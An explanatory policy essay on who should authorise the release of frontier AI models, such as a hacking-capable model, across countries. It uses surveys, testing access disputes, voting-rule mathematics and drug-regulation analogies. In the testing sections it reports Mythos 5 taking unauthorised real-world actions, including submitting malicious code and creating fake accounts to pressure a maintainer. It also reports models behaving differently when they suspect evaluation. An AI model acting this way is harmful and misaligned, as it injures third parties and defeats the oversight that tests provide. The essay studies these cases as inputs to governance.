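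Surveys collect opinions from people who did not volunteer them, but the answers depend on the questions asked. The Pew Research Center and a team from the University of Melbourne and KPMG ran two of the largest international surveys. The Future of Life Institute commissioned an American poll to accompany its statement.

| Survey, 2025 | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus a separate American sample | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | In the median country, 34 percent more concerned, 16 percent more excited, 42 percent equally both |
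| Pew | The same survey | Do you trust these powers to regulate AI effectively? | Medians of 53 percent for the EU, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China |
| Melbourne and KPMG | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | Is regulation of AI needed? | 70 percent said yes |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64 percent said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development |

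In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the American poll as 64 percent agreement with the statement, but the poll's wording suggests narrower support. Respondents wanted proof of safety. The answer they chose did not mention public buy-in, so the poll does not show that they wanted a say in the decision.

None of these questions was about approving or refusing a particular system. Someone who is worried about AI may still want their hospital to use the hacking model. Pew's question about trust is more relevant to permission from abroad. In most countries, few people trust the United States or China to regulate AI well, which makes it harder for either government to claim that its approval is good enough for everyone.

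Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn about a subject before they give their views. Organisers choose members at random so that the group roughly resembles the population, and the members hear from experts and discuss what they have learned. Belgium convened 60 people in early 2024 to advise on AI policy. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how chatbots should behave. Both consultations were useful, but neither group had the power to stop a company from launching an AI system.

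In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model, then trained one on the result. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility than the company's own, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). The essay cites this as evidence that public input can work, but argues that publishing principles makes a company transparent without giving it democratic authority. It leaves open which institution could supply that authority.

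### Asking country C's patients

*The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should be able to deliberate on the goals of AI systems, the use of data and the means of redress. For the hacking model, C could do this by choosing 100 residents at random, including hospital patients and staff. They would hear from the company, its critics and independent testers, then answer a specific question, such as whether the company may sell this version with these safeguards. C's parliament could promise in advance to treat a refusal as final, or to give public reasons for overruling it.

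Approval by such a panel would come closer to consent than a poll or a petition, because its members would know what they were accepting and could have refused. The consent would still be collective, so a patient who disagreed would remain exposed. The panel could also struggle to judge a model if the most important test results were secret. Its refusal would bind the company only in C, unless A had agreed by treaty to respect it.

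Consent also has to continue after deployment. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that people who consent to being governed must be able to withdraw that consent, and proposes that members of the public report problems with AI systems already in use. If reports from C's hospitals showed that the safeguards were failing, the panel could meet again and withdraw its approval. Withdrawing approval would work for a model on the company's own servers but not for published weights, so the members would need to know before approving publication that their decision could not be reversed.

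## What an outside authority must be able to examine

Anyone who has to approve the hacking model, whether a regulator in country B or a panel of C's patients, must first find out what it can do. The company knows most about that and has reasons not to share everything. If an approver sees only a summary the company wrote, its approval adds little to the company's own claims.

### Five things to ask for

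The approver needs the model itself, because a written description covers only what the developer thought to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in December 2026 how much hands-on testing can reveal. AISI told AI models to take control of the research department's computers in Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

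Developers worry that outside access will help someone steal or copy the model. The developer's home state may want to fix the flaws in its own computers before other governments learn which ones the model can find. Testing over the internet lowers the risk of theft, but it lets the developer watch the tester and end access at any time.

The approver also needs to test a version of the system without safeguards, as AISI did with OpenAI's models. This shows what the system could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards. The approver has to test the ordinary version too, to see how well the safeguards work.

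Testing a model without safeguards is risky. In July 2026 AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real harm resulted and has since tightened its test security. A developer could still reasonably refuse to give a version without safeguards to an agency with weaker defences.

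The company's own test results cover months of work, including failures and earlier versions, that no outside team could repeat. They can also contain trade secrets and instructions for misuse. The approver has to check which version was tested. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a more capable version errs on the side of caution, but a future test might use a version less capable than the one released.

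The authority must be able to examine a developer's security, because a thief who copies the model's weights will ignore the conditions of the approval. Companies dislike describing their defences because the description would help attackers. An inspector could instead visit the data centre and certify what kind of attacker it can withstand.

Finally, the approver needs to know the planned conditions of use: who the customers are, which tools the model can operate and how the company will watch for misuse. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like the June versions, differ only in their safeguards, so an approval that named only the model would cover two quite different products. The company may consider its customer list a commercial secret, and the home state may not want foreigners to know which of its agencies are on it.

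### Before training, internal use or release

The earlier an authority has to approve a model, the more harm it can prevent and the less it can examine.

| Approval needed before | What the authority can examine | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, predicted abilities and data centre security | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Internal use | The trained model | Accidents during the tests needed for approval |
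| Limited release | The model, its safeguards and a list of customers | Harm from months of use inside the company |
| Public release | All of this, plus the experience of the first customers | Harm from internal use and from those customers |

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier models in the United States, would have required approval at several of these points. It adapted the FAA's procedure for certifying new aircraft. Before using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, a company would submit the model's design, data, timetable, and safety and security measures, along with predictions of its abilities at intermediate points in training. The regulator would compare the predictions with test results and could pause training if the model improved much faster than expected.

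During training, the regulator and the company would agree on requirements for that particular model and on experiments to show that it met them. The company would carry out the experiments afterwards. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document stating how the company could deploy the model.

*Certified Safe* supports the comparison with aviation by noting that American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. A foreign government deciding whether to trust the home state's regulator should also count the two 737 MAX crashes abroad, which that figure leaves out.

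The design also depended on having few models to examine, and assumed that developers released a new generation every one to two years. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 by mid-November. A regulator could treat some of these as minor changes, but it would have to test them to know. Dangerous models may also fall below the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

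Approval before internal use has become more important since then. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never go on sale. According to Inc. Russia, the letter also says Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Such figures come partly from the developers' own estimates, but if they are roughly right, a model can influence the design of its successors before any foreign government has seen it.

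Only country A can make the company wait before training a model or using it at home, so other countries would need A's agreement to have a say at those stages.

### Waiting for Mythos

Without a legal right to access a model, a foreign agency can test it only if the developer agrees and the home state does not object. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The European Commission negotiated for several weeks before Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access at a meeting in San Francisco in late May.

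Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that the agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing and could use the Mythos model only for defence. ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. A regulator that could demand access to the model would not have to offer anything for it.

The talks over the type and scope of access lasted months, and the American order in June complicated them further. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1, released nine days earlier. OpenAI had been more forthcoming, since ENISA already had its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. The long wait for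 Mythos was therefore due at least as much to Anthropic and the US government as to any general difficulty in sharing models.

That same month, Mythos 5.1 became the first Anthropic model that Britain's AISI did not get to test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier.

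On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies".

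A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Business Standard noted that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that AISI take a leading role in AI safety. Britain had no legal basis for demanding the models, because the companies had let AISI test them voluntarily.

The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That month Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

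The American wish to go first is understandable when a model can find flaws in American hospitals' computers. But British hospitals face the same problem, and the request set no date for AISI's turn.

### What tests can miss

Even with full access, an approver may learn less than it hoped because models can suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. If a model behaves well only because it expects a test, the result may not predict how it will behave with real customers.

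The 96 percent figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs of such changes and found that awareness of a test seemed to affect a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer. Without this information, an approver cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

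Bad results are more informative than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think the setting is simulated.

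A low score on a hacking test may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. A high score shows that the model can hack, but not that it could break into a particular hospital. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which AISI's Zero Energy range was easier than a real network. No human defenders responded, some Windows protections were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

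Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the simpler network Mythos Preview took over in three of ten attempts in April also had no active defenders. Zero Energy added automated defences, but AISI still has not tested the models against people trying to stop them.

The American hacking benchmark is classified, which stops developers from training a model to pass it. But a regulator in B cannot repeat the test or find out what it covers, so B would have to take the American government's word for the result.

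Testing agencies are also short of people. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute examined more than 30 advanced systems in two years. AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Agencies can pay for test runs much more easily than they can find people to design the next test before the next model arrives. At the typical cost per run, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost only about $2,000.

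### Turning evidence into a permit

The approver still has to decide whether all this evidence is good enough. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes basing that decision on an AI Deployment Authorisation Score, which leads to a permit for one use in one jurisdiction. The score applies to a deployment, which consists of the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, the means of shutting it down and its intended use. A hospital using the hacking model to check its own network and a security company using it to check its customers' networks would therefore need different permits.

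Each deployment gets five scores from 0 to 100, with a range of uncertainty around each. For high-risk uses, the permit requires

L_i > τ_i for every dimension i,

where L_i is the lower end of the range and τ_i is the minimum that the jurisdiction has chosen. Suppose the hospital in B applies, with these invented numbers:

| Dimension | What it concerns | B's minimum | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
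| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | 70 | 82 | 76–88 |
| Alignment | Whether the system does what people and the law intend | 70 | 78 | 72–84 |
| Externality | Effects on third parties | 60 | 71 | 63–79 |
| Control | Whether people can override it or shut it down | 80 | 84 | 77–91 |
| Auditability | Quality of logs and records | 75 | 90 | 86–94 |

All five scores are above B's minimums and their average is 81, but B refuses the permit because the true score for control could be as low as 77. If the hospital adds a second shutdown switch and new tests give a range of 81–89 for control, it gets the permit. Another country with a minimum of 75 for control would have approved the first application.

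The permit would state its conditions and expiry date, and the authority could revoke it. It would also include a digital fingerprint of the evidence file, so anyone could detect later changes to the file.

Requiring a pass in every dimension is sensible, since good records should not make up for an unreliable off switch. But Saparning defines risk and externality as amounts of harm and requires high scores for approval, which taken literally would favour dangerous systems. In the example, a high score therefore means less harm. The ranges also depend on the quality of the tests. A model that recognised every test and behaved well only during testing could get a narrow range around the wrong score.

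Saparning expects the fingerprint to expose fake audits, but it would only reveal that someone had altered a report. A report that was false from the start would still match its fingerprint. He also expects insurers to enforce the system by refusing to cover deployments without a permit, which could work for hospitals but is unlikely to work for criminals.

Country C's patients count as third parties under "externality", but Country B chooses the minimum. If B set it at 20, C would have no way to object.

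### When an approval stops being valid

A change to any of the six parts can make an old approval unreliable. An update changes the model, sometimes drastically. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, though its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it. Updates can also weaken safeguards by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to attempts to get round their safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse, but he thinks this solved only part of the problem.

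New tools change what the system can do even if the model stays the same. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results on Zero Energy. An approval for a chatbot that explains software flaws should therefore not cover the same model once a customer connects it to a program that scans networks.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach the model about the hospital's equipment, and a criminal might use it to stop the model from refusing requests. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can inspect the examples and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. B could make those checks a condition of its approval.

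Once a model's weights are public, an expiry date on the permission, or its revocation, binds only people who choose to obey it. The outside authority should therefore judge the model as if its safeguards were gone, and allow for better tools that people may build later. Nobody can test the model with tools that do not exist yet, so the authority would have to leave a wide margin for error.

The company could reduce the uncertainty by offering the model only through its own servers for several months, while hospitals repaired the flaws it found. B would then have evidence from real use before deciding whether to allow publication of the weights. But if B agreed, it would in effect decide for country C too, because people there could download the weights the same day.

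## How adding approvers changes safety and delay

Requiring several governments to agree before a company publishes a hacking model's weights would reduce the chance that one government's mistake endangers them all. But each new approver might refuse a safe model by mistake, or take months to answer.

### When any country can say yes

Suppose any one of five governments can allow a company to publish a model, and all five want what is best for the world. Some overestimate the benefits and others underestimate them. The model comes out as soon as one approves, so the most optimistic government decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse, which doesn't depend on anyone being selfish or biased.

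In their model, an action has a true value to the world, and each government's estimate is that value plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each government has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N governments does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.159)^N.

This gives 58 percent for five governments and 97 percent for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet alone. Leaving the decision to national law does not help, because the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to permit it.

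With five governments and the same errors, a majority vote cuts the chance of a wrong approval from 58 percent to 3 percent. If governments cannot consult each other, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. A government deciding alone could act on any estimated value above 0, but when good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold for each of four governments is 1.

One objection is that people who ignored the majority have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may, for other reasons, have discouraged independent action too much. The case for waiting for others to agree is stronger for a model's weights than for most leaks, because nobody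 can take the weights back once they are released.

### When any country can say no

The same mathematics applies when any one government can block an action, which lets the most pessimistic government decide for everyone. If the action has a true value of +1 and any of five governments can block it, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will do so by mistake.

Governments may also withhold permission in order to get something in return. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, describes what happens when too many owners can each stop others from using something. In Moscow after communism, shops stood empty while kiosks on the street outside were full of goods, which Heller blamed on overlapping property rights. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, thinks other causes explain the kiosks better, since kiosks needed less credit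 than shops, and taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged larger businesses. Even if Sawers is right about Moscow, a company that needs many permissions still faces a bargaining problem.

Suppose a launch would harm nobody and earn the company $100 million, but ten governments can each veto it. If each asks for $15 million, the total is $150 million, so the company cancels the launch. A government that holds out until the other nine have agreed can demand most of the remaining profit, which gives all ten a reason to wait. Heller found that once such rights exist, gathering them back together can be "brutal and slow". It would be easier to limit the number of vetoes when drafting a treaty than to buy them out later.

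### Five reviewers

Most voting rules fall between these extremes. Suppose n reviewers examine a system independently, each approves it with probability p, and it needs at least k approvals. According to the formula in Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the chance of approval is

P(approved) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly j reviewers approve.

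If all n reviewers must approve (k = n), the result is the same as in a hierarchy, where a project goes up level by level and any level can stop it. If any one reviewer can approve the project alone (k = 1), Sah and Stiglitz call the arrangement a polyarchy. They compared the two in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), starting from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

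As an invented example, suppose each of five reviewers passes a safe AI system with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. The chance that either system is approved then depends heavily on the voting rule.

| Approvals needed | Safe systems approved | Dangerous systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26% |
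| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 67% |
| A single reviewer, for comparison | 90% | 20% |

Requiring approval from three of five reviewers stops more dangerous systems and fewer safe ones than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring all five to approve stops nearly every dangerous system, but it also stops four in ten safe ones. With 50 reviewers, a unanimity rule would let through only 0.5 percent of safe systems.

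The best rule depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they do. Suppose one system in 100 is dangerous. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, requiring three of five approvals is best if the harm from releasing a dangerous system is between about 4 and 140 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. Requiring four of five is best from there up to about 5,000 times, and unanimity is best above that. The harm from a chatbot that gives poor tax advice would be far below the 5,000 threshold, but the harm from a model that could help someone start a pandemic might be far above it. A government could therefore sensibly support a majority rule for most systems and unanimity for a few.

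### Waiting for the answers

Suppose each review takes 30 days on average, and its length follows an exponential distribution, which means that most reviews finish sooner but a few drag on much longer. If five reviews run one after another, they take 150 days on average. If all five start together, the last one finishes after an average of

30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 68.5 days.

The first four reviewers finish after 38.5 days on average, and the last takes another 30. Under a three-of-five rule, the launch can go ahead after 23.5 days if the first three reviewers to finish all approve. A majority rule therefore saves time, as well as letting more safe systems through.

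One advantage of reviewing in sequence is that the work can stop at the first refusal. If all five reviewers must approve, a dangerous system would need only 1.25 reviews on average before someone refused it or all five had approved it, while reviewing in parallel would mean starting all five. This matters when few people can test a frontier model.

Governments can run reviews in parallel only if they all have the model. In September 2026, the White House asked that American authorities examine new models before Britain did, which would have prevented parallel reviews. If the American review had to finish before four others could start together, the average wait would be 92.5 days.

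A deadline would limit the wait but put pressure on the reviewers. The American framework allows at most 30 days for its own review. In this example, all five reviewers would finish within 30 days only about 10% of the time.

### Shared mistakes, rivals and ways round

The formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, judge honestly and control every launch. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the share of safe systems approved, then the share of dangerous systems approved.

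| Situation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, honest reviewers | 59% / 0.03% | 99% / 5.8% | 100% / 67% |
| Half the time, all five rely on one test and agree | 75% / 10% | 95% / 13% | 95% / 44% |
| One reviewer always refuses | 0% / 0% | 95% / 2.7% | 100% / 59% |
| A refused developer can try one reviewer outside the scheme | 96% / 20% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 74% |

Shared tests weaken the case for unanimity the most. If all five governments rely on the same test half the time, unanimity approves about 300 times as many dangerous systems as it would with independent reviewers. If they always rely on it, they are no better than a single reviewer, whatever the voting rule. All five could easily make the same mistake if a model recognises a widely used test and behaves well only while taking it. To avoid this, some of them would have to design their own tests, even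 though sharing one would be quicker and cheaper.

A reviewer might refuse every foreign model to protect a company at home. Under unanimity, this blocks all of them, while a three-of-five rule lowers approvals of safe systems by only about four percentage points. If the same reviewer never answers, the average wait for three answers rises from 23.5 to 32.5 days, but under unanimity the wait never ends. If instead the developer's home state always approves its own company's models, the three-of-five rule lets through 18 percent of dangerous systems, up from 5.8 percent.

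An honest agency can also end up refusing everything. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written during the American restrictions of June 2026, argued that officials without a safety standard would keep refusing every request to release a model to the public. If that is right, adding a government without a published standard to a scheme that requires unanimous approval could stop launches as surely as adding a hostile government.

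In the last row of the table, country D is outside the scheme and has one reviewer as good as the others. A developer that the scheme refuses can launch from D instead. Under unanimity, 20 percent of dangerous systems are released this way, almost as many as if D alone had decided. If D reviews nothing, all dangerous systems can be released. Members could block a remote service from D only in their own markets.

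Moving to D would be hard for a company that needs American chips or whose home state controls its exports, so the 20 percent is a worst case. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a country that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding it, since only the other countries would be giving up some of their freedom to decide. For AI, however, excluding a country with a leading developer would make the scheme much weaker.

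### How long medicines wait

Medicines offer the best evidence on separate national approvals. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* followed 241 drugs approved by American or EU regulators between 2014 and 2018. Median review times ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months in the EU. Companies varied more in when they applied. The median delay between a drug's first application anywhere and its application in a given country was zero in the United States and 18.5 months in Australia. By the end of 2022, companies had submitted 71 percent of the drugs in Canada and 49 percent in Japan.

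More recent figures also show long waits before companies apply. Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026) gives the median gap between a company's first application anywhere and its application to each regulator:

| Regulator | Median gap |
|---|---|
| United States | None |
| EU | 69 days |
| Switzerland | 569 days |
| Canada | 670 days |
| Australia | 700 days |
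| Japan | 807 days |

Switzerland then took 413 days to process an application, including the company's own time. A faster Swiss review would therefore shorten the wait by less than half. Companies applied sooner in larger markets, and about six months sooner for drugs with moderate or high medical value. A small country that requires its own approval for AI models should expect to wait mainly because developers apply elsewhere first.

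Drug regulators shorten the wait by sharing reviews. Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland do this through the Access Consortium. Usually one agency examines most of the scientific evidence, the others check its work, and each country makes its own decision. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025), a review written partly at the drug company Eli Lilly, reports that these countries received applications for shared reviews 68 to 93 days after the FDA did, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. The shared reviews were only 5 days shorter in Canada, but 102 days shorter in Switzerland.

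Governments could share the work of examining AI models in the same way, but if they all relied on one agency's examination, they could again all make the same mistakes. The consortium's members also found work-sharing too slow during the COVID-19 pandemic, and frontier models change faster than most medicines.

Drug regulators rarely refuse a drug in the end. In the study of 241 drugs, each regulator turned down at most 2 percent. If five reviewers each approved 98 percent of safe AI systems, all five would approve 90 percent of them, compared with 59 percent in the example. But the study included only drugs that American or EU regulators had approved, so it left out drugs that both had rejected. Drug companies also know roughly what evidence regulators want, while AI developers do not yet know this for frontier models.

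### Whether slower regulators prevent harm

The best-known case of a slow regulator preventing harm is thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s. The FDA was still holding up its approval when evidence emerged that it caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

Testing whether slower approval is usually safer requires more than one famous case. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) examined 309 new medical devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for other differences, the rate for EU-first devices was 2.9 times as high, with a plausible range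 of 1.4 to 6.2.

*Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* describes how private, for-profit notified bodies certified devices in the EU at that time. A device needed only one certificate, so the system resembled the one-of-five rule. But companies may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first, and a device's faults often show up in the first patients to use it. The comparison therefore does not show how much harm a stricter European system would have prevented.

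Deadlines make it possible to compare decisions by the same regulator. A 1992 law gave the FDA target dates for its reviews. Harvard News Office (2008) reports research by Daniel Carpenter, who found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved in the months after the deadline. The FDA disputed this. Its own figures also showed more withdrawals, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Carpenter's team stood by the result, according to CTV News. Withdrawals are rare, at around 2 percent of approved drugs in developed countries.

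If Carpenter is right, a 30-day limit on reviewing AI models could lead officials to approve models they have not finished testing. A government could reduce that risk by letting reviewers extend the deadline once if they publish their reasons.

People also die waiting for drugs that work. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article that argues for faster access to treatments, cites a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He found that a 1962 American law requiring proof that drugs work had greatly slowed new treatments without measurably improving safety. The article also reports an estimate that trials for pancreatic cancer should accept a 24 to 28 percent risk of passing an ineffective drug, instead of the usual 2.5 percent, because the patients have so little time. The same reasoning supports a looser rule for an AI system that helps dying patients and puts few other people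 at risk.

The evidence on harm from drugs applies less well to AI than the evidence on delay. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so the FDA could protect Americans from thalidomide while other countries sold it. American patients also did not have to wait for Japan to approve their medicines. Country C cannot protect its hospitals from the hacking model by reviewing it more slowly. It would need a vote on the launch itself, and under a unanimous rule, hospitals everywhere would have to wait for the slowest government.

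## Proposals for an international body that would authorise AI

Country C could vote on the launch itself only if governments created an international body with power over country A, and no such body exists. Most proposed bodies would judge things like a country's laws or a company's plans for training a model, rather than a launch.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows inspections and supply controls from the nuclear industry. The strictest design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would jointly control the training of powerful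 models. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes binding rules only for a few extreme risks.

| Design | Who applies | What needs approval | Who decides | Evidence | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | A country | Its system for regulating AI | The organisation; its voting rules are open | An audit of laws and enforcement | Members bar imports and may cut off chips |
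| Nuclear-style licensing | A company at home, and its country abroad | Training runs and releases, and the national licensing system | National regulators, which an international agency checks | Risk assessments, independent tests, data centre audits | The company may not proceed; an uncertified country gets no advanced chips |
| Superintelligence agreement | A country, for its developers | Each medium-sized training run | American and Chinese inspectors, each with a veto | Code, training data and visits | The run may not start |
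| Narrow binding core | Open | Open; the rules cover only the most powerful models | Open; a UN panel reviews the threshold | Computing power and demonstrated ability | Open |

### Certifying countries

A country that wants a certificate from the proposed International AI Organization would first pass a licensing law that meets the organisation's standards. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences. The first would cover developing and deploying models trained with more than perhaps 10^24 operations, the second would cover the companies that train them, and the third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators of these data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

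Auditors would then check whether A has adopted the standards and can enforce them. They would look at results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it grades countries on 11 outcomes in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. If A passed, its own regulator would decide whether the company may launch the hacking model. The organisation would examine the model only if A asked.

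Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators, partly because international inspectors would learn how the best models work and might take that knowledge home. They note that some countries are believed to have obtained nuclear secrets this way through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The certificate matters because members change their trade laws to bar goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop selling those countries chips and models. International trade law would limit how they did this. Aviation already has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries but can't ground planes, so the American aviation regulator decides whether airlines from a country that falls short may fly to the United States. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add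 American routes for more than two years.

### Why punishment becomes the default

Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries whose laws ban imports from uncertified countries. When a country loses its certificate, the other members' bans then apply without any new decision. A government that wants to spare that country has to persuade the other members to change the rules.

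This would work well against a country that the others can do without. If A were the United States, B would have to bar American AI and much of what people make with it, or lose its own certificate. B might prefer to leave the scheme. Trager and colleagues admit that if a few important markets left, others could follow one after another.

Poorer countries have less choice. One might have no AI developers and no AI regulator, but have clothing factories that use an American model to design shirts. Under one version of the rule, members would accept the shirts as long as the model came from a certified country. Trager and colleagues also describe a stricter version for AI products, in which every country in the supply chain needs a certificate. If members applied that version to shirts, the factories could no longer export to them because their government had no AI regulator, even though nobody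 in the country had built a dangerous system.

FATF's public "grey list" of countries with weak controls gives some idea of the possible cost. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that capital inflows to listed countries fell by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. An import ban could hurt more, because the grey list is only a warning.

The organisation could make joining cheaper by monitoring companies for governments that cannot afford a regulator. Those governments would still have to impose the penalties, and a small state may struggle to fine a large foreign company. Poorer countries might also have little influence over the standards. Trager and colleagues list votes weighted by GDP, permanent seats and decisions by consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved, all of which favour those states. However, they also want seats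 on the board for states without frontier developers.

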